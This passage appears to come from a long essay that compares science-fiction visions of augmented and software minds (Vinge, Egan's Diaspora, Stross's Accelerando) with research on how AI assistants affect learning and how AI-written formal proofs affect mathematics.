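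The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but on the exam, the students who had used it scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced with books, and they didn't realize they had learned less. The hinting version raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users did only about as well on the exam as the students with books. The harm therefore depended on how the tool worked. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong, so the effects could be larger or smaller with today's models. A more accurate chatbot teaches fewer mistakes but gives students less reason to check its answers.

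The hinting version resembles the help Mike gets in Vinge's *Spectrum* story from the giant lizard who hired him. The lizard called his work a cliché and paid him to help other students, but it never did the work for him. At the end, Mike compares the lizard's English with that of his teacher, Louise Chumlig, and realizes that they are probably the same person. He concludes that there may be people who help others "on a time scale of years", and that these people are called teachers. The Turkish trial covered four sessions, so it can't show what years of practice with either chatbot would do.

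Working adults can fail to learn for the same reason as students. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for it. Each had two short tasks to do with Trio, and a randomly chosen half were given an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for the group without it. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

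Programmers who handed the assistant the whole job tended to score below 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65 percent or more. Asking questions may have helped them learn, but the programmers chose their own approach, and those who asked questions may have been keener to learn from the start. The sample is also small, and the quiz came right after the task. Someone who used Trio every day for six months might well learn it with or without an assistant.

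None of these studies can show whether people still need the missing skill, because all of them measured it by taking the tool away. A doctor whose AI never fails may not need to find adenomas unaided, just as the owner of Parker's card doesn't need to know how to shelve a book. In the Trio experiment, though, the gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers need that skill even while using the assistant, because they have to notice its mistakes.

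## How are minds made and changed in Diaspora?

Doctors in *Rainbows End* repair damaged brains and the military loads skills into healthy ones, but everybody still has a brain. Most people in *Diaspora* don't. They live as software, so they can edit the way they think, and they can have children without a pregnancy or a body. The first chapter follows one such child, Yatima, from a string of code to the moment ve first thinks about verself. (Ve, vis and ver are the pronouns Egan uses for people without a gender, which includes most citizens.)

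### Citizens, fleshers and gleisners

In Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), Egan described the software citizens of the polises as a major branch of our descendants. Konishi polis, where Yatima grows up, lies 200 meters under the Siberian tundra and keeps backups all over the solar system. According to Yee, when a flesher uploads into a polis, microscopic machines copy the brain. According to Call to Reason's *A Book*, Konishi is devoted to mathematics, Ashton-Laval to art, and Carter-Zimmerman to the physical universe.

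Among the fleshers, the statics have left their genes alone and the exuberants have altered theirs. The Publishers Weekly review of *Diaspora* (1998) points out that these alterations have made it hard for fleshers to communicate with one another. The New Atlantis mentions the dream apes, who chose to give up speech and some higher thought to be closer to nature. Biological augmentation has therefore not raised all fleshers' abilities together, and the bridgers of Atlanta spend their lives trying to close the gaps between them.

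Gleisners are robots shaped like fleshers and run by software minds. According to Kirkus Reviews, they could live in a polis but insist on dealing with the physical world directly and at its own pace. Some citizens look down on anyone with a body and call them "bacteria with spaceships".

Citizens in 2975 live an estimated thousand times as fast as fleshers. They measure time in tau, and a citizen experiences roughly one second per tau. Egan heads the first chapter with the same date in two forms, 23,387,025,000,000 tau and 15 May 2975. The polis clock started at the beginning of 2065, about 28.7 billion seconds earlier, so it has averaged 814 tau per second. The current rate should be higher, because polis hardware has improved since 2065. A citizen named Inoshiro remarks that 300,000 years is ten thousand teratau, or ten thousand trillion tau, which works out to 1,056 tau per second. Inoshiro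 is using round numbers, so the estimate here is rounded to a thousand. At that rate, a citizen running at full speed waits fifty minutes for a flesher to finish a three-second sentence.

### A seed with a billion instructions

Every citizen born in Konishi grows from a mind seed, a string of instructions that works like a genome. The founders of the polis translated the first seeds from human DNA nine centuries before Yatima's birth. They kept the broad functions of brain development and left out the biochemical detail.

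A mind seed has a billion fields, each holding one of 64 possible six-bit instructions. This closely matches the human genome, whose three billion or so letters would make about a billion three-letter words of genetic code, each also with 64 possibilities.

The translation lost some of the variety in human DNA and made the old knowledge of gene functions useless. If Konishi never varied the seed, its society might stagnate, but careless changes could drive children insane. The citizens leave this problem to the conceptory, a program with no mind of its own that creates new citizens and records what each change to the seed does.

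The conceptory's records divide the fields into three types. Infrastructure fields build the architecture that all citizens share, and only one instruction in each leads to a working mind. A trait field accepts several instructions with known effects, from opposite temperaments to differences as trivial as the creases on a palm. In an indeterminate field, the conceptory has tried only one instruction, and nobody knows what the other 63 would do.

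Most children have parents, sometimes as many as twenty, who influence their traits. An orphan such as Yatima has none. The conceptory chooses safe instructions at random for the orphan's trait fields, then picks a thousand indeterminate fields and fills those at random too. It makes an orphan about once every thirty years to test what the untried instructions do.

The conceptory, the software that creates new minds, has to grow an orphan from an altered mind seed to find out what the change does. A few dozen instructions make a small program called a shaper, and fifteen million shapers affect one another as the mind develops. In most cases, the only reliable way to predict the result of a change would be to perform every computation that the altered seed would perform, and doing so would already create a person.

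This reduces the advantage of being software, because predicting what an edit will do may be as hard in code as in living tissue. Egan makes the point about seeds, but it presumably also applies to an adult who wants to become more intelligent in a way nobody has tried.

### From waves of numbers to inner speech

The conceptory puts the seed into an empty region of memory called the womb. When the womb first reads the seed, it fills this space with waves of numbers, one on top of another. After forty waves, most places in the womb differ from the places around them, and the seed scatters a hundred copies of itself among them. The copies are identical, but one instruction makes the womb skip ahead in each copy to a point that depends on the local pattern. Copies in different places therefore start building different parts of the mind. Similarly, the cells of a flower bud share the same DNA,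 and chemical cues determine which of them form petals.

Egan calls each reading an iteration, and later iterations repeat the process at finer scales. By the eighth, the womb contains a hundred trillion copies of the seed. Some copies stop building and send pulses through the half-finished networks. The pulses carry no information but show which connections are useful. Shapers keep the junctions where enough pulses arrive together and remove others. Sandberg (1997), in *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, recognized real ideas in this account, including Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

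By the two-hundredth iteration, the orphan can receive images and language but can't make sense of them. It requests data from thousands of invalid addresses before it reaches the polis library and receives a picture of a lion along with the word for it. It then requests the same lion repeatedly, until the circuits that detect change stop responding. With only a drive to find patterns, the orphan might never have left the lion, while a drive for novelty alone would have sent it jumping between unrelated pictures and learning very little. The balance between its two drives leads it to connected material that keeps changing, such as moving images.

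By iteration 500, this browsing has produced ten thousand recognizers, each for a single word or image. The recognizers form links, so the shape of a lion makes the "antelope chase" recognizer more sensitive. It sometimes fires before any antelope appears, which means the orphan has begun to expect things. By iteration 1,000, the links have developed into what Egan calls symbols. Unlike a recognizer, which only registers whether a lion is there, the lion symbol can bring up everything the orphan associates with lions when none is in sight.

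Inner speech begins around iteration 2,000, when symbols start competing for the orphan's output channels. Nobody else is listening, but the output channels also connect internally to the input channels, so the orphan hears whatever the winning symbols produce. These symbols reduce a scene full of birds, grass, dust and insects to "Lion chasing antelope."

The orphan is now almost half a million tau old, which is nearly six days of experience, or about eight minutes for a flesher. It has a vocabulary of ten thousand words and a simple stream of consciousness, but it doesn't know that it exists.

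### How the orphan discovers itself

Soon after iteration 5,000, the orphan begins looking for something that will answer it. The library never does, so the orphan wanders until it finds a public square and meets three young citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca. They play a game in which they point at each person and say a name. When Gabriel points at the orphan, it moves its viewpoint back to see what is there and finds its own icon, the image that other citizens see. It takes this for a fourth citizen who does whatever the orphan wants. It later names this citizen Yatima, the Swahili word for "orphan", after a lion cub in the library whose mother has died.

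The orphan also has to learn that other people have minds. Its symbol for the fourth citizen includes the orphan's own goals, since these predict what the fourth citizen will do. Its symbol for Inoshiro copies this structure, so the orphan keeps predicting that Inoshiro will carry out the orphan's plans. After repeated failures, the link to the orphan's goals fades, leaving a crude model of a separate mind that the orphan can adjust until it fits Inoshiro's behavior.

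Blanca then takes the orphan to watch the gleisners use a laser to nudge an asteroid that might otherwise hit the Earth in 300,000 years. The orphan sees that the rock is moving in a straight line, thinks the crowd may not realize this, and flies in front of it to show them. Then the laser fires and changes the rock's course very slightly, which is what everybody had come to see. Inoshiro is furious. When Gabriel asks why Inoshiro thinks Yatima did it, the orphan replies that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks.

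Yatima is the only citizen whose thoughts the orphan can know for certain, so a separate model of Yatima's mind is redundant. The network replaces it with connections back to the orphan's own mind. "I know what I'm thinking," Yatima says, and Egan soon stops calling the orphan "it".

Call to Reason praises this account for containing nothing magical, but objects that Egan treats self-awareness as central to consciousness. The review quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that a mind with a database of people could easily have an entry for itself. But Yatima starts out as such an entry, and Egan gives the orphan a stream of consciousness long before it has any idea of itself. The objection is stronger against Konishi's rules, which give the orphan no rights until it becomes self-aware.

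### Consent

Until then, the conceptory inspects the orphan after every iteration and is ready to end its development at the first sign of a fault. It could try to repair the fault, but a small repair might not fit the rest of the mind, and one extensive enough to be safe could replace the orphan with parts copied from earlier, healthy minds.

On the 5,023rd check, the orphan meets every criterion for self-awareness. The conceptory gives Yatima a public and a private cryptographic key for proving vis identity. It also gives up control of the womb, which becomes Yatima's exoself, a layer of software around the mind that only Yatima can reprogram.

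From this point, nobody can alter Yatima without vis consent. Egan stresses that the founders built this protection into the deepest level of the polis, so it is more than a law or custom. It protects citizens from anyone who thinks they could be improved, but a citizen who goes insane may be too damaged to authorize treatment, or even to choose to die. Such a citizen could suffer for teratau, each more than 30,000 years of experience. That is why the citizens have told the conceptory to be so cautious before this point.

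This caution means the conceptory may destroy a mind over a fault that would have turned out to be harmless. By then the orphan can already think in words and get restless, so it might also be able to suffer. In a 1998 interview with the online magazine *noise!*, Egan worried that people might unknowingly create conscious software and make it suffer greatly. His example was a simulation, meant to replace animal experiments, that felt as much pain as a lab rat, an animal that would presumably fail Konishi's test for citizenship.

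### What an adult can change

Yee writes that citizens can directly modify their perception, cognitive abilities and motivations. Some of their senses already go far beyond human ones. At the asteroid, Yatima sees stars in "colors" from radio waves to gamma rays, and receives the rock's mass and spin as tags, which work rather like smells. Ve can't understand the tags at first, since a citizen still has to learn what the data from a new sense means.

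Citizens can put on bodies too. The New Atlantis describes a scene near the end of the novel in which Yatima's friend Paolo, who has calmly decided to die, takes the form of an ancestral human. He immediately starts trembling and sweating, and changes back with relief. A flesher couldn't get rid of the fear so easily. The New Atlantis interprets Paolo's choice as Stoicism rather than contempt for the body, since he wants to try the body at an important moment but won't base his decision on its fear.

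Citizens can also choose how fast their minds run. Those of Lokhande polis run so slowly that they can watch mountains erode, according to Call to Reason. Citizens can copy themselves, and the copies can sometimes merge again. Carter-Zimmerman sends copies of the whole polis to other stars. Copying protects against loss and lets someone be in many places, but each copy begins with the same understanding as the original, so making more copies wouldn't necessarily solve a problem that the original couldn't.

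An outlook is software that a citizen runs to change or stabilize vis own values and tastes. During the long flight to the stars, one group stays awake at normal speed while most of the others suspend themselves. Those in the group run outlooks that keep them delighted with the universe, which helps them stay sane. An outlook can therefore be a sensible tool for a task that would make an unaltered person miserable.

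After witnessing the deaths of most of the fleshers, Inoshiro adopts an outlook that removes any concern for the physical world. Yatima argues against it without success. A citizen has to decide whether to drop an outlook using the values they hold at the time, and Inoshiro's now come from the outlook. Yatima can't remove the outlook either, because the consent rule protects a citizen's exoself even when the citizen has used it to shut out every reason to change back. The outlook has ended Inoshiro's grief, but whether the old Inoshiro has survived the change is a separate question.

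### An ordinary life

Egan told *noise!* that he wanted to show this world through an insider who finds it normal. In his earlier novel *Permutation City*, people have just begun to copy their minds into software, and the experience is traumatic. In *Diaspora*, civilization has existed as software for nine hundred years by 2975. He wanted it to seem "perfectly ordinary to be software" and strange to have a body. He also suspected that the better he did this, the more it would put some readers off.

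Many readers struggled with the novel. Andy Sawyer, who taught it for several years, recalls in Strange Horizons that it completely baffled most of his literature students, though one or two in each group found it exhilarating. Publishers Weekly said it often read like a series of loosely connected graduate theses, and Yee wrote that none of the characters "ever really comes to life". But Kirkus Reviews called the book "utterly compelling" and worth the considerable effort.

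In a 1998 interview with the Spanish magazine *Gigamesh*, Egan agreed that these characters were further from him and his readers than any he had written. He said he was trying to be honest about the future, since people who could reshape themselves would hardly spend centuries imitating us. This is a good reason for making them strange, but it doesn't fully answer Yee's criticism that they were lifeless despite being recognizably human. Sandberg, who loved the book, also thought the citizens were "pretty human in many ways", and supposed that a novel needs characters readers can identify with.

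Egan later gave some support to that view. In 2009 he told *Aurealis*, an Australian magazine, that he was fairly conservative about how minds would change, because there was little point in writing a novel about experiences readers couldn't relate to. He may also have found a way around Campbell's objection to stories about superhuman minds by following Vinge's advice to write about such minds as children. In the first chapter, for example, Yatima is a baby who wants someone to play with.

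Yatima has plenty to learn, including mathematics, but starts with the same kind of mind as the other citizens and never has to catch up with them from a human brain. Robert Gu, by contrast, returns to school and has to unlearn old habits and admit that a teenager knows more than he does. Creating minds like Yatima's lets humanity keep pace through its descendants, but this does little to help people already alive in bodies.

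The fleshers are in that position. At the asteroid, Inoshiro cheerfully points out that one slip of the laser would kill them, while Konishi's citizens would survive in their backups. Twenty-one years later, a burst of gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars devastates the Earth. The polises survive, and their citizens offer uploading to the surviving fleshers. According to Sandberg, only one main character has ever had a biological body. That is Orlando, a flesher from Atlanta, who enters the polis as an adult after losing his partner Liana in the disaster.

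## What is left for mathematicians to do in the Truth Mines?

The second chapter of *Diaspora* takes place three days after Yatima becomes a citizen, which is about eight years of experience at a thousand times a flesher's speed. Yatima and a tutor, Radiya, now study mathematics together in the Truth Mines, although neither needs it to earn a living and either could look up any known proof in an instant.

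### Axioms, tunnels and theorems

The Truth Mines are a virtual place where visitors can walk through axioms, theorems and the proofs joining them. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. In the Mines, axioms and definitions are glowing objects in caverns, and each sends out a tag containing its full text.

One cavern holds the definition of a topological space, which is a set of points with just enough structure to say how they connect, but no distances or angles. A single tunnel leads into the cavern from the earlier ideas the definition depends on. Half a dozen tunnels slope downward out of it, each following one of the definition's implications. Gems along the way mark intermediate results, each reached from the last by a valid step of reasoning. Each tunnel eventually reaches a theorem, and someone standing there can walk back and find every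 assumption it rests on.

The Mines contain every result that fleshers and their descendants have proved, and any citizen may visit. Nothing in the Mines is sealed, unlike the machines in *Rainbows End*.

Yatima once asked Radiya why a mindless program couldn't find all the theorems and save everybody the effort. Radiya recited prime numbers until Yatima begged ver to stop, then said ve could go on like that forever without discovering anything else. Radiya explained that with one axiom and ten permitted steps of reasoning, there are ten statements to explore after one step, ten billion after ten, and a hundred billion billion after twenty. Ten billion programs could explore all the statements at ten steps, but at twenty steps each program would have ten billion statements to explore, nearly all of them as dull as the list of primes.

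Yatima suggested cleverer programs that could learn from examples, make conjectures and aim for proofs. Radiya admitted that this might work, but didn't see why citizens should give up the pleasure of doing it themselves.

### Why nobody can flatten a sphere

Yatima comes to the lesson with a question about curvature. A surface can start out with no geometry, only a pattern of connections between its points, and Yatima had assumed that anyone could then add whatever distances and angles they liked. If so, it should be possible to make any surface flat, meaning that the angles of every triangle on it add up to 180 degrees. But Yatima can't find a way to do this for a sphere, or prove that it's impossible.

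Radiya asks about a torus first, which is the surface of a ring doughnut. An ordinary doughnut isn't flat. The circle around its inner edge is shorter than the circle around its outer edge, so a sheet of paper wrapped around it would crumple or tear. Yatima has solved this with a fourth dimension, and Egan's notes on the chapter give the formulas. Let a be the distance from the center of the hole to the middle of the tube, and b the radius of the tube. The angle A goes around the hole and the angle B around the tube. A point on the ordinary doughnut has three coordinates:

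((a − b cos B) cos A, (a − b cos B) sin A, b sin B)

Its distance from the central axis is a − b cos B, which is different on the inside and the outside. Yatima's version moves that variation into a fourth coordinate:

(a cos A, a sin A, b sin B, b cos B)

Every circle around the hole now has length 2πa, and every circle around the tube has length 2πb. A rectangle with sides of those lengths would roll up into this torus without stretching.

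No such trick works for the sphere, and the reason is its Euler number, or Euler characteristic, which stays the same however the surface is bent. When a surface is cut into polygons, this is the number of faces minus the number of edges plus the number of corners. Cutting a sphere along its equator and along two circles through the poles gives 8 triangles, 12 edges and 6 corners, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Erasing the line between two triangles removes one face and one edge, so the total is still 2.

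Suppose a closed surface is flat and cut into F triangles. Each triangle has three edges and shares each of them with one neighbor, so there are 3F/2 edges. The triangles' angles add up to 180F degrees. They must also add up to 360 degrees around every corner, so there are F/2 corners. The Euler number is therefore F − 3F/2 + F/2, which is zero. A sphere has an Euler number of 2, so it can't be made flat in a space of any number of dimensions.

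Yatima then sets off through the Mines toward the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which says how much curvature a surface must have. Danny Reviews describes Egan's explanation of the theorem as one of the book's "warmups". For any closed surface, it states:

total curvature = 2π × Euler characteristic

Curvature here is a number at each point, positive where the surface is domed, negative where it is saddle-shaped and zero where it is flat. Mathematicians add it up over the whole surface to get the total. A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r² everywhere and an area of 4πr², so its total is (1/r²)(4πr²) = 4π, which is 2π × 2. The radius cancels out. A planet is much less curved than a marble at any one point, but it has so much more surface that the totals are the same.

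The Euler characteristic of a torus is 0, so its total curvature must also be 0. On an ordinary doughnut, the domed outer half contributes 4π, as much as a whole sphere, and the saddle-shaped inner half contributes −4π. Yatima's torus in four-dimensional space has the same total because it has no curvature at any point.

### Having the proof and understanding it

Yatima's exoself could copy the entire contents of the Mines into vis mind at once. Ve doesn't do this because it would make the facts hardly any easier to reach and wouldn't help ver understand them.

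In Egan's account, understanding an idea means tying it to so many others that it changes how a person thinks about all of them. Yatima wants to see curvature in many settings, work through dozens of examples and find several ways of picturing it. Curvature can mean that a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees, that a flat sheet has to stretch to cover a surface, or that there are too few or too many parallel lines.

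On the sphere with eight triangles, each triangle has three right angles, so its angles total 270 degrees. That is 90 more than in a flat triangle, which makes an excess of 720 degrees for all eight. Pressing each triangle flat turns the sphere into an octahedron. Each triangle's angles now total 180 degrees, but the four 60-degree angles that meet at each of the six corners make only 240. Each corner is therefore 120 degrees short of a full turn, and the six shortfalls total 720. A cardboard box has eight corners, each 90 degrees short, which also makes 720. In radians, which the theorem uses, 720 degrees is 4π.

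Someone could check every line of a proof of Gauss–Bonnet without noticing its connection to cardboard boxes. Seeing that connection would let them predict, without measuring, that the corners of a soccer ball made from flat panels also fall short by 720 degrees in total.

Yatima rejects a second, more tempting shortcut. The library has stored how thousands of earlier miners came to understand these theorems, and Yatima could graft that understanding into vis mind. Ve would immediately catch up with the miners who are extending the tunnels, but would think about mathematics exactly as they do and could only follow them. To find something new, ve needs a map of the Mines that nobody else has drawn.

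The graft would let Yatima understand mathematics but not add to it. Egan may overstate the danger, since human students absorb a great deal from their teachers and some still have ideas of their own. Yatima could presumably accept a few grafts and explore the rest unaided.

### Lean and mathlib

Mathematicians have started to build something like the Mines. They write definitions, theorems and proofs in the language of Lean, a program Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, which checks that each step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* says that mathematicians have embraced Lean more widely than any other proof checker. Its main library, mathlib, stores definitions, theorems and proofs that anyone can use in a new proof. A user can also use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on, which is much like walking back up the tunnels.

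Mathlib is still far smaller than the Mines. According to ACM at Illinois' *Making Mathematics Open Source* (2025), it contained 116,770 definitions in October 2025 and covered over half of a standard undergraduate mathematics course.

Mathematicians often begin a large project with a blueprint, which maps the statements they will need and how each depends on the others. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University made one for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers worked through the pieces on weekends, and a workshop finished them in June 2025. The Simons Foundation points out that other researchers can reuse those pieces indefinitely.

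Another project with a blueprint began in March 2024, when Maryna Viazovska and a student, Sidharth Hariharan, started translating into Lean her 2016 proof of which arrangement packs equal spheres most densely in eight-dimensional space. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work reached its goal in February 2026, but that Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., carried out the final stages. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, Gauss helped finish the eight-dimensional case in five days and formalized the related proof in 24 dimensions, which came to more than 200,000 lines, in two weeks.

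Sources differ on the length of the formal proof. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) reports that Gauss shortened its work from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000 before release. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on the project, told Scientific American that the 24-dimensional proof was around 120,000 lines. The two figures may refer to different versions.

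Nobody has to read all those lines to trust them, because every step in Lean applies a fixed rule and a program checks each one. A proof of 200,000 lines can be as certain as a proof of ten lines, but people still have to make sure that the definitions and the final statement mean what they are supposed to mean.

Yet the mathematician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, called the formalization "close to worthless" on its own. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. Her team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for future work. They had used AI and welcomed its contributions, but they hadn't expected a company to finish the formalization in secret. Hariharan told *Scientific American* that they had set aside part of it for an undergraduate's thesis. The student would have worked through that part step by step, but Gauss produced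 the finished formalization instead.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis objects that the code has no intelligible interface, and doubts that anyone would want to merge it into mathlib. When mathlib contributors define something, they also prove the basic facts that others are likely to need, in a general form and under sensible names. The next person can then use those facts without unpacking the definition. A program searching for a proof of one theorem doesn't have to do this. It may prove a useful fact only for the case at hand, in the middle of a long argument where nobody will find it. In the Mines, such a proof would look like a long tunnel with no side passages.

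People can still cite the theorem at the end of such a tunnel, and sometimes that is all they want. But mathematicians had been able to cite Viazovska's theorem for years before Gauss formalized its proof. The code may improve, because Math, Inc. has promised to revise it with the team.

### How AI-written proofs differ

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, has tried to measure what is missing. His preprint compares mathlib with several collections of AI-written proofs, the largest being 96 projects from a library that OpenAI released. One test concerns repeated arguments, which an author could instead prove once as a separate result and then cite. Aryal calculated how much shorter this could make each proof, and what share of that reduction its author had achieved. The share was 73 percent in mathlib and 31 percent in OpenAI's proofs. Among proofs that didn't use Lean's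 automatic tools, the gap was narrower, at 86 percent to 55.

He also looked at intermediate claims, the gems along the tunnel. Including them made the proof larger in 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 percent in mathlib. Some of that difference may be because people have spent years tidying mathlib. An extra claim can also help a reader even if it makes the proof longer. The finding on repetition is more informative, because a result that someone states once and reuses is often one that other people can use too.

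Proofs in ordinary language can have similar faults. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems. Several of the answers were correct, but Daniel Litt, quoted by Bessis, found many of them so badly written that they were very hard to check. Human authors had invented useful objects and terms as they went along, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

But a machine's proof can also give people ideas to build on. At a panel recorded for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Kontorovich described how a GPT model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. A week later, human mathematicians used the ideas in its solution to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem. They were able to do this because they could read the solution and understand why it worked.

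These systems are the cleverer programs that Yatima suggested. Radiya's arithmetic still rules out a blind search through every possible proof, but the systems don't search blindly. The case for doing mathematics by hand therefore now depends on the pleasure of it and on what people learn from it.

### Thurston's answer

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought the purpose of mathematics was learning. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which he rejected the idea that progress is measured in theorems, comparing it to the mistake of someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote. Radiya makes almost the same joke about primes in the novel, which was published three years after the essay.

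Thurston returned to the subject in 2010, when an undergraduate asked on the website MathOverflow what an ordinary person could contribute to mathematics. According to Bessis, he answered that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He valued even Fermat's Last Theorem mainly for the ideas people had developed in trying to prove it.

Mathematicians are now using this view to explain what AI hasn't taken over. Collas calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work. Machines can produce this residue easily, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding. Bessis explains why the difference between proof and understanding used to matter less. Mathematicians gave jobs and prizes to people who proved hard theorems, and this worked because proving one nearly always required a new idea. If a machine can prove a theorem without producing an idea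 that anyone else can use, a prize for the proof no longer serves its purpose of rewarding new ideas.

Avigad reaches a similar position without relying on Thurston. He wrote in March that mathematicians would be better off if AI relieved the tedium and helped them enjoy and understand the subject, but would lose something important if it got in the way. By August he was more specific about the loss, noting in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that it is hard to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. He also worries that scientists and engineers may stop using mathematics to understand what they are doing and just ask an AI. Yang-Hui He, quoted in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Mathematician's Essay*, expects mathematicians to end up as interpreters of machine proofs.

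People outside mathematics might reasonably ask why this should matter to them. Someone who buys a book online relies on encryption based on number theory, which works whether or not they understand it. Avigad takes the question seriously. Colleagues remind him that people still play chess professionally although computers are much better at it, but this doesn't reassure him much, because schools don't require every child to learn chess. If enjoyment is the best argument for teaching mathematics, he thinks mathematicians will have a hard time.

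Nobody in Konishi has to persuade a government or a university to pay for the Mines, so pleasure is reason enough for Radiya to work in them.

### What citizens can see

Citizens can also change themselves to suit the mathematics. When Yatima shows Radiya the torus, they jump onto its surface, where light follows the curve of the ground and they can see their own backs in the distance. Later in the novel, citizens who enter a universe with five spatial dimensions adapt their vision to it. Egan's readers can't do that, so to illustrate the flat torus on his website, he had to draw three dimensions and use shading for the fourth.

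Human mathematicians do change how they see things, but through training that can take a generation. Avigad quotes a 1964 letter in which Carl Ludwig Siegel, a distinguished number theorist, complained that a book by Serge Lang had made Siegel's own discoveries unintelligible. He compared Lang's abstract style to a pig let loose in a beautiful garden, and feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century. The kind of abstraction he hated is now part of an ordinary mathematical education. Some proofs that look impenetrable today may become readable in the same way.

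Each human student has to learn from the beginning, whereas citizens could copy a finished understanding from one mind to another, although Yatima thinks this unwise. Citizens also don't age, so a proof that takes a century to understand is still worth starting to learn.

### Mathematics outside the Mines

Yatima leaves the Mines. According to Egan, the neutron stars that ruin the Earth collide seven million years earlier than anybody expected, so something is wrong with the citizens' physics. Yatima moves from Konishi to Carter-Zimmerman, the polis devoted to the physical universe, and joins the search for an explanation.

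Most of the search is mathematical. The citizens' best theory describes elementary particles as the mouths of tiny wormholes in a space with extra dimensions. They spend centuries building a machine to open wormholes large enough for travel, then find that going through one is as long a trip as going around. Blanca, one of the first citizens Yatima met, later works out a version of the theory that explains why. An older species, the Transmuters, left a message on a distant planet warning of a much bigger disaster. Those who survive it do so by escaping into the five-dimensional universe, the only way out.

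Another expedition finds huge living carpets floating in an alien ocean. Egan named them after the mathematician Hao Wang, who studied square tiles with colored edges that must match their neighbors. With suitable tiles, each row determines the next, like successive states of a computer, so adding rows can carry out a calculation. The carpets do this with molecules. They look like seaweed, but one explorer analyzes their patterns mathematically and finds that they are computing a sixteen-dimensional world inhabited by conscious creatures.

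The explorers would have missed these creatures without abstract mathematics. The creatures themselves live entirely inside a calculation and don't know the ocean exists. When an interviewer for *Gigamesh* suggested in 1998 that the Truth Mines were solipsistic, Egan replied that ignoring the external world for "an abstract life of the mind" carried certain dangers, but that abstraction could also be "the key to understanding the physical world".

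### Yatima alone

At the end of the novel, Yatima and Paolo follow the Transmuters' trail through one universe after another but never meet them. Paolo decides he has done enough and dies. Yatima, now alone, goes back to the Truth Mines to look for the invariants of consciousness, meaning whatever has stayed the same in ver since ve was an orphan. The Euler number of a surface is also an invariant, because it stays the same however much the surface bends.

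This could be a retreat like Inoshiro's, which Yatima argued against. Yatima is now also turning away from the physical world to live among abstractions. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Diaspora* lists the perils of solipsism among the questions the characters argue about as they try to remain human, and a mind alone with its theorems seems to be what worried them.

But Inoshiro used software to stop caring while people who needed help were still alive. Yatima has crossed a vast number of universes and isn't abandoning anybody. Ve loved mathematics before any of this began, and chooses it again with vis own values intact. Ve also still has a question ve badly wants to answer, so ve is doing much more than passing the time.

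The ending is therefore closer to fulfilment for Yatima, but it is harder to say the same for mathematics as Thurston saw it. He told the undergraduate on MathOverflow that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians" who pass on what they understand. Yatima can still discover things and understand them as deeply as ve likes, but no other miner is likely to follow vis work.

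## How does augmentation work in Accelerando, and what does it cost?

*Accelerando* follows three generations of the Macx family, who become software gradually, unlike Yatima, who is software from the start. It begins with a man who has an ordinary brain and a jacket full of computers. Its nine linked stories are set years apart, so equipment that looks eccentric in one is often standard in a later one.

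Stross (2005) says *Accelerando* took him five years to write. *Asimov's SF Magazine* published the stories one at a time between June 2001 and December 2004. Kirkus Reviews calls the book a fix-up, a novel assembled from existing stories, and describes Manfred Macx as the central figure of the first three. His daughter Amber takes over in the fourth.

### Manfred's exocortex

Manfred thinks up strange but workable business ideas and gives them to people who then get rich. In return they look after him. A consumer group pays for his hotel suite, a Scottish band pays for his bus pass, and he can fly free with six airlines. He patents many of his ideas and signs the rights over to a foundation that makes them available to everyone.

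He can do this because computers outside his skull do part of his remembering and thinking. Together they form his exocortex, which Stross usually calls a metacortex. His jacket holds sixty-four small supercomputing clusters, four to a pocket. Programs called agents filter the news, translate an argument in German at the next table, and look things up when a stranger's phone call puzzles him. His glasses show him the results.

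Manfred still has the ideas himself. When one occurs to him, he sends off software threads to check whether the design is feasible and report back while he thinks about something else. During one afternoon in Amsterdam, he files for a couple of patents from a canal boat and writes a diary entry. By the time he has bought a present for his ex-fiancée Pamela, he knows that two of his ideas are worthwhile and has given them away.

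Manfred Macx has patented a way to automate patenting with genetic algorithms, which produce many variations on a design, keep the best and vary those again. The algorithms patent everything they can derive from the description of a problem, so he gets every possible better mousetrap instead of just one. Some patent attorneys in Reno are convinced that "Manfred Macx" is a name shared by a group of anonymous hackers.

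Manfred takes in more than a megabyte of text a day to stay current, along with several gigabytes of sound and video. A megabyte of plain English is about 170,000 words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute over eleven hours. He skims a book of popular philosophy while he brushes his teeth. Even so, he wakes up one morning to a reminder from his glasses that he is six hours behind.

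Manfred's equipment is more like a private staff than the wearable computers in *Rainbows End*, which mostly connect people to others who know things. He therefore needs less help from other people to produce an idea, but he depends more on the equipment and on whoever controls it. In the first story, Pamela stuns him, ties him to a bed and plugs his glasses into her own computer, so she can feed him lies through a device he normally trusts.

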